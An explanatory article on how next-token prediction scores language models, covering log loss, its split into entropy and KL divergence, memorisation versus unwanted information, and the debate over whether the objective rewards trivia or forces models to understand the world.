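# Next-token prediction, the memorising of unwanted information, and alignment

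## How next-token training scores a model

Developers first train large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, by next-token prediction. The model works through a very large body of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text (a token). The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that this token gets a slightly higher probability next time.

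Most of that text comes from the web. It includes proofs and recipes, but also minor-league football results, misspelt product reviews and privacy policies, and the training score covers all of it. Some researchers think that training on this score makes models learn useless facts and habits in place of abilities people want. Others think that predicting everything is what produces those abilities. The dispute matters for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and much of it depends on what the score includes and leaves out.

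### From tokens to whole texts

A token is the unit of text that a model predicts. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before training. The usual kind starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbouring pairs until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 to 200,000 entries, so a common English word is normally one token while a rare surname is split into several. Given the text so far, a model outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a toy model with a four-word vocabulary. After the words "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

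Each such prediction covers one token. The chain rule of probability turns them into a probability for a whole text:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = P(x_1)\, P(x_2 \mid x_1)\, P(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots P(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of the whole text is the probability of the first token, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the last token. This rule is exact and holds without any assumptions about language. No text precedes the first token, but *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), another textbook, explains that a marker at the start of each document supplies the missing context.

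### Log loss

Products of many probabilities soon become tiny. In the same textbook's chapter on simpler models, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) compute the probability of the short sentence "I want English food" as 0.000031 under a model that looks only one word back. Multiplying thousands of such probabilities would give a number too small for a computer to represent. Logarithms avoid this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

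Log loss, the training score, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, or in nats (about 1.44 bits each) when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a document about an invented sculptor begins "Marian Pryce was" and continues "born in Ludlow", where each of the last three words is one token.

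| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| born | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| in | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Ludlow | 1/1024 | 10 bits |

By the chain rule, the three words together have a probability of 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/1024 = 1/16,384, or 2 to the power of −14. That is 14 bits in total, so the loss is 14/3, or about 4.7 bits per token. The town contributes 10 of the 14 bits.

At each position, only the probability the model gave the true token enters the sum, regardless of how it divided the rest among wrong tokens. A probability near zero on the true token adds a very large penalty, so a model scores better by giving unlikely tokens some probability than by ruling them out. During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even where its own predictions were different.

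### What the loss is made of

Write *p* for the true distribution of documents, meaning the probabilities with which the world produces them, and *q* for the model's distribution. The expected loss on a whole document splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log q(x)] \;=\; \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(x)]}_{\text{entropy of } p} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]}_{\text{KL divergence of } q \text{ from } p}$$

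Here $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average over documents that *p* produces. The identity follows from adding and subtracting log *p*. Dividing both sides by the number of tokens gives the loss per token. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove the identity for whole documents. They show that the entropy equals the number of tokens times the loss per token, minus the KL divergence.

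Jurafsky and Martin borrow a horse-race example from an older textbook that shows both parts of the loss. In a race of eight horses, one wins with probability 1/2, the next with 1/4, then 1/8 and 1/16, and the last four with 1/64 each. A forecaster who has these probabilities exactly right still has an average loss of 2 bits per race. This is the entropy, which no forecaster can reduce because the outcome is partly random. A forecaster who gives every horse 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. The extra bit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the loss added by using the wrong distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

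In text, the entropy comes from the several ways a sentence can continue. The KL term covers everything the model has yet to get right, including grammar and arithmetic, and can also include particular facts. If many documents say that Marian Pryce was born in Ludlow, the true distribution puts a high probability on "Ludlow" after the words that introduce it, and a model without the fact has a higher KL divergence. If an author picked the town on a whim, the resulting loss is part of the entropy, and no general competence would remove it.

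Some of the KL term may be impossible to remove in practice. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". The number fully determines the continuation, so the continuation adds nothing to the entropy, but for large enough numbers of this kind no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. "Irreducible" loss is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor with unlimited computing power.

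Nobody has the true distribution of real text, so researchers can only bound the irreducible part of the loss or estimate it by extrapolation. They usually measure loss per byte, because token lengths can differ between models. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves that the total entropy of a text source stays the same under any tokenizer that allows exact recovery of the original. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among the models it compares, about 0.71 bits per byte, as an upper bound on the entropy of its texts. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses other texts and extrapolates from the losses of released models to an irreducible loss of about 0.59 bits per byte. The best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, scored 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored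 0.682.

On those figures, the best model's excess is small, about 0.04 bits per byte, or 7% of its loss. The extrapolated floor is a working assumption, though, and the paper tries other values too. Rare errors also have little effect on an average. Losing ten bits on an obscure fact once in every million bytes adds only 0.00001 bits per byte to a model's score.

### Why this is maximum likelihood

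Maximum likelihood estimation is a general method of fitting a model to data by choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In Jurafsky and Martin's simplest example, a word occurs 400 times in a million words of text. The estimate that makes this count most probable is the word's frequency, 400/1,000,000, or 0.0004.

The parameters that minimise total log loss are also the ones that give the corpus the highest probability. By the chain rule, the token losses in a document add up to minus the logarithm of the document's probability. The logarithm increases with its argument, so a lower total loss means a higher probability.

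The identity above concerns the true distribution, but developers have only a finite corpus. As *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes, the sum over samples matches the expected loss only in the limit of infinitely many samples. On a finite corpus, a model with enough capacity can push its training loss below the irreducible entropy by memorising the text. It can give "Ludlow" a probability near 1 because the sentence was in the corpus, even if the author chose the town by tossing a coin. That gain vanishes on new documents, so researchers also measure loss on text they kept out of training.

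### What the formula leaves out

The standard loss gives every token a weight of 1, though a loss could instead weight each token by how much people care about it. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reprints the loss line from nanoGPT, a compact open program for training such models. In that listing, the loss function takes only the model's scores and the true next tokens as inputs.

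In the sculptor example, raising the probability of "in" from 1/2 to nearly 1 lowers the loss by about one bit, and so does raising the probability of "Ludlow" from 1/1024 to 1/512. The loss falls by about the same amount whether the model improves on English phrasing or on a detail about one person, which is the basis of the complaint that all tokens count equally.

The method is general because the loss is calculated the same way regardless of content. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences whose last word a model might learn to predict. One ends by calling roses, dahlias and peonies "flowers", another gives the square root of 4, and a third names Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*. A fourth begins "The professor said that he", and a model trained on enough sentences like it may learn to associate professors only with men. The same formula applies to all four, and it can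 be used outside language too. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) applies the same loss, with the same split into entropy and KL divergence, to jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions.

The makeup of the corpus can give important text more weight. A sentence that appears a thousand times counts a thousand times, and developers decide which pages to drop. But frequency on the web is a rough guide to what people need, and the formula doesn't distinguish the useful tokens within a document from the rest.

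### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far describes pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a large corpus. It produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its corpus and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into a product, and Jurafsky and Martin describe two steps. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and the score is still log loss. In preference alignment, they give it pairs of continuations with one marked as better, usually by people, and train it to produce the better kind, often by reinforcement learning (training by reward).

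Real training pipelines have more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes building the base model through pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts, then training it further with supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining and post-training differ mainly in how the targets are chosen. In pretraining, the target is whatever token comes next in the text, whereas in post-training people choose examples or rewards because they want the behaviour. The mathematics can differ less, since instruction tuning uses the same formula as pretraining.

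### Memorisation and unwanted information

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model's ability to recite a passage, which is what people usually mean by memorisation, doesn't prove that the model has memorised it. They point out that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string, and that a model may produce a correct string by working it out. Their example is a training document that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that outputs this number may have memorised it or calculated it.

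Morris and colleagues therefore separate memorisation from generalisation. Generalisation is what a model has learned about the process that produced its training data. Memorisation is the information it holds about particular training examples beyond that. To measure memorisation, they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the process. If the reference model needs 14 bits to predict a passage and the trained model needs 6, the trained model has memorised 8 bits of it. If the trained model does no better than the reference model, it has memorised nothing. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so whatever a model retains of them is memorisation. The researchers used such strings to estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

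Under this definition, a model that completes "The capital of France is" hasn't memorised anything in particular, because many documents contain the fact and the reference model predicts it just as well. Marian Pryce's birthplace is harder to classify. For real text, the reference is a larger model trained on much more data, so whether predicting "Ludlow" counts as memorising depends on whether that larger corpus also mentioned her. The choice of reference model therefore affects whether a model counts as memorising a fact or knowing it.

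Unwanted information is a different notion. It means facts or regularities in the training text that the people using a model have no use for, and it comes in three kinds:

- Arbitrary facts, such as the names of small towns, which nobody could work out from anything else they know.
- Surface habits, meaning regularities in how people write, such as the typical typo "Their are" for "There are".
- The wording of particular documents, for instance the exact sentences of one news story or one software licence.

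Only the wording of particular documents is clearly memorised in the strict sense. Common typos recur across millions of pages, so a model that predicts them has generalised, even if nobody wanted it to. Learning an arbitrary fact can be memorisation or generalisation, depending on how often the fact appears. An argument about memorisation therefore doesn't automatically apply to unwanted information, or vice versa.

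Which information is unwanted also depends on the user. A genealogist may need a birthplace that most people would call trivia. Common typos are noise to a mathematician but help a spelling corrector identify the word a typist meant. A lawyer who asks about a licence needs its exact words rather than the gist. Developers pretrain a model before they know who will use it or for what, so even a loss that gave some tokens more weight than others would depend on someone's guess about future questions.

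## The case that the objective rewards the wrong patterns

People who built their models by next-token prediction have made this complaint themselves. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists among the model's limitations that its training objective "weights every token equally", without regard to which tokens are most important to predict.

The same passage raises two other doubts. A useful assistant may have to take actions towards a goal, not just make predictions, and a model that has only read text lacks much of the context people get from living in the world. The paper therefore expects pure prediction to hit limits as models grow, and expects developers to need other methods as well. It suggests learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, or adding images. Developers have since adopted the first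 two as post-training, but they kept the same pretraining loss and continued to make pretraining runs larger. The paper was right about what developers would add, but this doesn't show that more prediction training had stopped improving models.

GPT-3 also had faults that looked like effects of a badly chosen objective. Its longer samples sometimes contradicted themselves or lost the thread, and in informal tests it struggled with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. It was also trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" treats the objective as one possible cause among several, another being that GPT-3 processes text only from left to right. It cites earlier work that gained from tailoring prediction to entities of interest, but doesn't test a weighted loss on GPT-3.

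### Why local patterns earn more

In 2021 some alignment researchers used this complaint to predict the order in which models learn patterns. Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so the value of learning a pattern is the number of tokens it affects times the bits it saves on each. Low-order patterns, which are local regularities such as spelling and grammar, affect almost every token. High-order patterns, such as logical consistency, depend on many parts of a text together and usually affect only a few tokens. A model that has mastered grammar but not facts will therefore have a much lower loss than one that has mastered facts but not grammar.

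In a hypothetical corpus of a million tokens, better grammar would reduce a half-trained model's loss by 0.1 bits on each of 300,000 tokens. This is a small improvement, like raising the probability of the correct token from 0.50 to about 0.54. Learning a certain kind of logical step would reduce the loss by 2 bits on each of 1,000 tokens, equivalent to going from four equally likely suspects in a detective story to certainty about one.

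| Pattern | Tokens affected | Saving per token | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 300,000 | 0.1 bits | 30,000 bits |
| Logical step | 1,000 | 2 bits | 2,000 bits |

Learning the logical step would lower the loss on each token that depends on it 20 times as much as learning the grammar would on each grammar token. But there are 300 times as many grammar tokens, so learning the grammar would lower the total loss 15 times as much. Averaged over the whole corpus, the reduction would be 0.03 bits per token for the grammar and 0.002 for the logical step.

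Trivia can compete with logic in the same way. If the corpus mentions each of ten small towns 20 times, and knowing the name saves 10 bits per mention, those ten names save 2,000 bits in total, as much as the logical step, and there are far more than ten towns in the world. Typing errors add many more small regularities, because a model that predicts human text has to predict human mistakes. In the extreme case these researchers described, a model would use a great deal of capacity on town names and typos before it made any progress on logic. They left open whether larger models would stall there or eventually run out of trivia to learn.

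The objective can reward a model for reproducing mistakes. The blogger nost (2021), also known as nostalgebraist, points out in *larger language models may disappoint you* that the training text comes from writers with every degree of ignorance, so a good predictor has to guess which errors the current writer will make. If a pupil's homework says that 7 × 8 is 54, the loss is lowest for a model that predicted 54. nost uses this to make a different point, that a model's answers to ordinary prompts can badly understate what it has learned. A model that predicts 54 from the pupil and 56 from a textbook has learned both the right answer and the kind of mistake pupils make.

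The argument about order is incomplete because it considers how many bits a pattern saves but not how much capacity it takes to store. Suppose the grammar in the example takes up 3,000 bits of the model's capacity and the logical step takes up 100. Grammar then saves 10 bits for each bit of capacity and logic saves 20, so a model with limited capacity does better to learn the logic first. With grammar at 3,000 bits, it comes first only if the logical step takes up more than 200. The argument therefore depends on logic taking up enough capacity, which is plausible but is an assumption about neural networks that doesn't follow from the loss.

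The total reduction in loss from learning a pattern still affects how quickly the model learns it. Each training step moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the average loss, and a pattern that affects 300,000 tokens contributes more to that average than one that affects 1,000. GPT-3's excellent grammar and wandering plots fit this account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that logic is harder to learn under any objective.

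### Whether capacity goes to the weakest area

nost reached a related conclusion from the shape of the loss. Log loss is convex, which here means that the same amount of added probability is worth more where the model is doing badly. In the sculptor example, adding less than 0.001 to the probability of "Ludlow" saved as much as adding nearly 0.5 to that of "in". nost infers that training spreads skill as evenly as possible over everything in the corpus, including clickbait, physics preprints and garbled scans of eighteenth-century law books. Each extra unit of capacity goes mostly to whatever the model does worst.

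If that were right, the complaint would be more serious. The model would devote capacity to the garbled law books because it predicted them badly, whether or not anyone wanted them. Progress would also be gradual, with a small model already passable at most things and a larger one slightly better at all of them.

The trouble is that training doesn't hand out probability. The scarce resource is capacity, and doubling the true token's probability saves one bit wherever it starts. What matters is how many bits a unit of capacity saves in each area, and how common the area is. Let $w_i$ be the share of the corpus that belongs to area $i$, and $L_i(c_i)$ the loss per token there when the area has capacity $c_i$. The best division of a total capacity $C$ then solves

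$$\min_{c_1, c_2, \ldots} \; \sum_i w_i L_i(c_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i = C, \quad c_i \ge 0$$

When returns diminish smoothly, the solution divides capacity so that every area receiving some has the same marginal reduction in loss, $-w_i L_i'(c_i)$. An area gets none if its first unit of capacity would reduce the loss by less than this. If all areas were equally common and equally hard, they would get equal shares. But a model can stay terrible at garbled law books because they are rare or because each improvement takes too much capacity.

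Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) came close to a direct test in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. They trained models on various mixtures, then tested whether the models correctly completed sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

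A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of the training text or less, and its accuracy rose steadily only once the share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero accuracy up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none.

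On nost's account this shouldn't happen, because the models were very bad at biographies and extra capacity should have gone there first. Gu and colleagues instead compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items with the most value for their size. Each unit of capacity used on the biographies reduces the loss by the same amount, because all the facts are equally common. Each unit used on web text reduces it a lot at first and then less and less, as the model runs out of easier patterns. The best policy is to use all the capacity on web text until the benefit of adding more falls to that of the biographies, and only then to start on the biographies.

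This explanation predicts that removing some of the biographies can increase the number a model learns, because each remaining one appears more often and becomes worth storing. The researchers confirmed this by keeping about 56% of the 1.28 million biographies, which raised the larger model's accuracy from near zero to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy stayed near zero. Their theory also predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 and measured 1.152. At the measured value, doubling the parameters cuts the required frequency by slightly more than half.

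*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reaches a similar result in a much simpler setting. It works out how a small network should divide its internal dimensions among the features of its input. Many features get either a whole dimension or none, depending on how much each one affects the loss.

Some early evidence from large models also went against an even spread. nost had published the post as an unfinished draft, with a warning about claims the author no longer fully endorsed. An added note described preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Performance on two of the example tasks improved smoothly with model size, but performance on two others improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. Thresholds would explain the jumps better than convexity does, though four examples from 2021 are weak evidence.

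The threshold result also changes the argument about town names. Each small town's name is rare, so a small model should skip most of them rather than memorise them before learning logic. But useful skills can fall below the threshold too. Gu and colleagues took a corpus of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with clear worked examples of finding the slope between two points. When they mixed this corpus into web text, the models' ability to calculate slopes appeared just as abruptly as their knowledge of biographies had. A model can therefore fail to learn a procedure that people want because the corpus rarely requires it. This supports the case against the objective better than the convexity argument does.

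One limit of the theory is that it assumes the two kinds of text share no information. That is nearly true of invented biographies and web pages, but a general reasoning skill would save bits in many kinds of text.

### People against small models

If the objective mostly rewards word choice and trivia, a system could become very good at it without reasoning well. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people with models at predicting the next token. They recruited 60 participants from the staff and advisers of their AI safety lab, Redwood Research, and from a Facebook group, and paid them $30 an hour. Each participant worked through a random stretch of web text, guessing the single most likely next token and then seeing the true one before guessing again.

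Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took roughly five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap comes from the format, since the participants hadn't studied how the tokenizer splits words. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether it shrank because people had struggled with word fragments or because the filter removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. No one practises this game for years, as professionals practise chess, so the best possible human score is also unknown.

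Guessing the top token isn't quite what models do in training, where the score depends on the probability they gave the true one. People can't write down 50,000 probabilities, so in a second experiment the researchers asked 54 participants for ratios. Each question showed a passage and two candidate tokens, the true one and one that a small GPT-2 model had produced. Participants chose one of eleven values, from 1% to 99%, for the chance that a given candidate was the true one. Ratios of this kind are enough to recover a probability:

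$$h(y \mid c) = \left( \sum_{x} \frac{h(x \mid c)}{h(y \mid c)} \right)^{-1}$$

Here $h$ is the person's probability, $c$ is the passage, $y$ is the true token, and the sum runs over every token $x$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and someone thinks each of the two wrong ones is half as likely as the right one. The sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, so the person gives the right one a probability of 1/2. For the real vocabulary, the researchers estimated the sum from a small sample of likely tokens.

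People did worse than small GPT-2 models on this measure too. This result is less secure than the first because it covers only 120 tokens, and the method assumes that all participants share the same probabilities and penalises people who are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs. Some participants also found the scoring rule hard to understand.

Even so, people write more coherently than GPT-2 does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to give a probability to every possible continuation, and so has to use capacity on features that don't affect whether the text makes sense.

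In an earlier blog post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the same researchers wrote that much of the task consists of guessing sentence structure and word choice, which most applications don't need. They thought next-token prediction probably teaches a model less per bit of data than other tasks could, but that it was still the best pretraining task because the data is so cheap.

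*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models can store more general knowledge than people, which may explain part of their lead in prediction, and that a system that beats people at prediction may still plan poorly. Both points fit the case against the objective fairly well, since a model can predict better than people by knowing more names, without reasoning.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay on the differences between brains and neural networks, treats the result as a puzzle and suggests that people are better at predicting the more important tokens. It offers no measurements, but arithmetic shows how this could be true even if people predict worse overall. Suppose that 10 tokens in every 1,000 are important. A person's loss is 4 bits on each ordinary token and 1 bit on each important one, while a model's is 3 bits and 6 bits. Over 1,000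 tokens, the person's total loss is 3,970 bits and the model's is 3,030, so the model does better by almost 1 bit per token even though it does 5 bits worse on each important token.

The comparison shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee good reasoning, at least at the level reached by these models, which all date from 2021 or earlier. But a model with 125 million parameters may be too small to reason well however it is trained, so the comparison doesn't show that the capacity used for word choice would have produced reasoning under another objective. According to the same essay, models still improve in every way when developers scale up next-token pretraining. That would be surprising if the extra capacity went only to surface habits.

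### Pixels and labels

Researchers working on images and sound made a similar argument before GPT-3. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) points out that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, while a label for what it shows contains far fewer (10 bits for one of 1,024 categories). The paper argues that a model that has to reconstruct every detail wastes capacity on the complex relationships within the data and often ignores the wider context.

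Text has the same imbalance. At the estimated floor of 0.59 bits per byte, a page of 3,000 bytes contains about 1,800 bits, and whether the argument on the page is valid is a single bit. This comparison overstates the problem, because most of those 1,800 bits are random, and learning general patterns can't help a model predict them on a new page. Only predictable details compete with the argument's validity for the model's capacity. In a photograph, such details include the grain of wood or the way a shadow falls across a wall.

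As a remedy, van den Oord and colleagues changed what the model had to predict. Their network compresses each short stretch of a recording into a list of numbers, then learns to pick out the true future stretch from a set of decoys. It can do this without reproducing the recording in detail. They could also vary how far ahead the network had to look and test how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from what the network had learned.

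When the network predicted only two steps ahead, or 20 milliseconds, the classifier was right 28.5% of the time, hardly better than the 27.6% with an untrained network. At twelve steps, accuracy rose to 64.6%, compared with 74.6% for a network that the researchers trained directly on labelled speech sounds. They explain that the next instant of a signal is usually a smooth continuation of the last one, so a model can predict it from local detail. Predicting further ahead takes more knowledge of the overall structure.

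This is good evidence that the choice of target affects what a network learns. It applies only partly to text, because the next word of a sentence is much harder to guess from the previous word than the next hundredth of a second of sound is from the one before. Van den Oord and colleagues acknowledge that a target with very little information also has a drawback. Networks that learn to classify images tend to lose information about colour and number, which is useful for writing a caption but not for naming the object.

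## The case that predicting everything forces understanding

Defenders of next-token prediction can accept that grammar and trivia bring the largest early gains. They argue that once these easy gains run out, a model can lower its loss only by modelling whatever produced the text, including what the writers knew and how they reasoned. On this view, it helps that the loss covers every token, because a model can't reach the lowest loss without learning to predict the hard ones.

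### What remains after the easy patterns

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, sets out the best-known version of this argument. People constantly write text that depends on logic, cause and effect, and history, usually without stating any of it. Branwen describes a model learning to predict such text, using illustrative figures based partly on watching small networks that predicted one character at a time.

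| Loss in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every byte is equally likely |
| about 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how plurals and punctuation work |
| just under 3 | Which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
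| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |

By the last stage, mistakes that any reader would notice barely affect the score. One of Branwen's examples is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on that word, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. If a story describes someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead, the loss from the mistake is even smaller per character.

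Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest". To remove these last bits of prediction error, a model would need the knowledge that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, or the ability to keep track of a dozen schemers at a dinner party. Branwen compares this to human decisions. Almost everyone handles ordinary actions well, but one bad choice among millions can put a person in prison, so a small average improvement can matter a great deal if it affects the most important decisions.

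Branwen also explains why a model wouldn't simply memorise its way to a low loss. A network memorises answers first because that is easiest. Branwen guesses that it could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition takes up. But there are 10 billion ways to pair two numbers of up to five digits, and the web contains a great deal of arithmetic. Once the stored answers take up more space than the method would, the network can lower its loss using less space by learning the method. This works for addition because one short rule covers so many cases, but not for the names of small towns, which follow no such rule.

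The weakest part of the argument is its human benchmark. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and asked how anyone could deny that a model understood text if it predicted it that well. But Branwen had found no measurement of people on GPT-2's web text, and in Redwood Research's later experiments people predicted text worse than small GPT-2 models did. Kimi-K2-Base also scored below 0.7, at 0.638 bits per byte, though on different text. GPT-2 plainly reasoned worse than the people it beat, so human-level loss can't be the point where a model starts to understand. The argument has to rely on the loss of a perfect predictor, which nobody knows exactly.

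Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, put the argument more briefly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well enough means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that the statistics of human writing come from people's thoughts and feelings, so a good enough predictor could infer those from the text. In a March 2023 talk, quoted in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, he described what the network learns as a "compressed, abstract, usable representation".

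Patel asked whether a predictor of human text could do better than people. Sutskever answered that one could ask it what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person exists. The training loss supports this claim less than it supports the claim that prediction forces understanding, because training rewards a model for predicting the people who wrote the corpus, including their mistakes. Predicting someone wiser than all of them requires extrapolation.

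*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* (If Anyone Builds It) makes the basic point with a transcript of a student questioning a physics professor. The professor thinks silently before answering, so the transcript contains the answer but none of the thinking. A model that reliably predicts answers to new questions therefore needs some substitute for that thinking.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. In Cao and Vempala's factoring example, the writer can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model predicting from left to right gets the product first and must factor it to predict the primes.

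### Resolution

In 2021, the alignment researchers who expected models to learn grammar before logic also explained why a model might come to represent the world that produced its text. They used "resolution" to mean how far a body of data narrows down the possible states of the world. Text has low resolution if many different worlds would have produced it.

A model could predict Wikipedia articles in three ways. It could learn only the correlations between words. It could represent sunsets, geese and cups of coffee, along with the people who write about them. Or it could simulate every particle on Earth, including those in Wikipedia's editors. All three could produce the same text, but if the model only has to predict Wikipedia, learning word correlations takes by far the least computation.

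Now suppose developers add tweets to the training data. A model of word correlations has to learn them almost from scratch, apart from the grammar. A model that represents people can reuse most of what it has. As developers add more kinds of data, the cost of separate correlations rises faster than the cost of the shared model. With $m$ kinds of data, the shared model is cheaper when

$$W + \sum_{i=1}^{m} t_i \;<\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

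Here $W$ is the capacity needed to represent people and things, $t_i$ is the extra capacity needed to turn that representation into data of kind $i$, and $s_i$ is the capacity needed to model kind $i$ by its surface correlations alone. Suppose $W$ is 50 units, each $t_i$ is 2 and each $s_i$ is 10. For Wikipedia alone, the shared model needs 52 units, while modelling the surface correlations takes 10. With seven kinds of data, the shared model needs 64 units and modelling the correlations takes 70. Simulating particles would make $W$ so large that no realistic amount of data could justify it.

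The researchers' example was a coin toss. If the data is only a list of heads and tails, a random number generator predicts it as well as anything can, at one bit per toss. Simulating the physics would take more computation without lowering the loss, because the list doesn't record how anyone threw the coin. But a high-resolution video at 60 frames a second, with about 8.3 million pixels per frame, contains roughly 12 billion bits per second before compression. The first few frames show the coin's position, speed and spin, which largely determine where it appears in later frames. It's then easier to simulate the coin and work out what the video should look like than to learn the correlations between pixels directly.

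This idea accounts for patterns that several kinds of text share, which Gu and colleagues' threshold theory leaves out. A pattern that helps predict tweets, recipes and court reports can pass the threshold even when the name of a small town can't.

Some evidence for this comes from outside language. Branwen cites video-game experiments in which agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and did worse on others, whereas agents trained on thousands began to generalise. For language models, the 2021 researchers offered mainly intuition, and only experiments on models' internal representations can show whether it is right. They also noted that text is a lossy record of the world. Modelling what people think about a physical process is often much easier than modelling the process itself, so a model of ordinary text may learn the popular account of how a bicycle stays upright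 without learning the mechanics.

### A theorem about longer passages

The arguments so far are informal, but Cao and Vempala prove a related result about whether a model that predicts one token at a time also gets longer passages right.

A distinguisher is a test that takes the start of a document and the next *k* tokens, then outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 when those tokens contain an arithmetic mistake. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the real ones, averaged over positions in real documents. If a test finds mistakes in 3% of the model's continuations and 1% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.02.

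The theorem applies to recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a text one token at a time and carry a set of internal values forward as working memory. Choose a passage length *k*, a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and limits on the size and running time of the distinguishers. Then pick a model size at random from a suitable range and find the network of that size with the lowest loss. Do the same for a slightly larger size. If the loss falls by less than $\varepsilon^2/4k$, keep the smaller network. With probability at least 0.9, this procedure needs only those two sizes, and no distinguisher within the limits has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. If $\ell$ is the maximum size of a distinguisher, the size of the network is at most

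$$O\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon^4}\,(\ell + k)\right)$$

This means the size grows no faster than a constant times the expression in brackets. It doesn't depend on the length of the document.

The proof turns any distinguisher into a way of lowering the loss. Suppose a distinguisher has advantage $\alpha$ against a model. Cao and Vempala build a new model that contains the distinguisher and reduces the probability of continuations for which it outputs 1. This lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token and makes the network only modestly larger. So if the best network of a slightly larger size has almost the same loss, no such distinguisher can exist. This condition holds for most sizes in the range, because the loss can't keep falling by large steps forever.

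This is a reply to the complaint about the objective. Nobody has to specify in the training procedure that logic matters, or even know how to test for it. If a small network could detect the model's logical errors, a somewhat larger model could have a lower loss.

The theorem applies much less directly to the models that companies train. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size, while real training adjusts the model gradually and isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum. Most large language models are transformers, which process text differently from RNNs. The proof also uses the expected loss over the true distribution of documents, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents a real training run would need.

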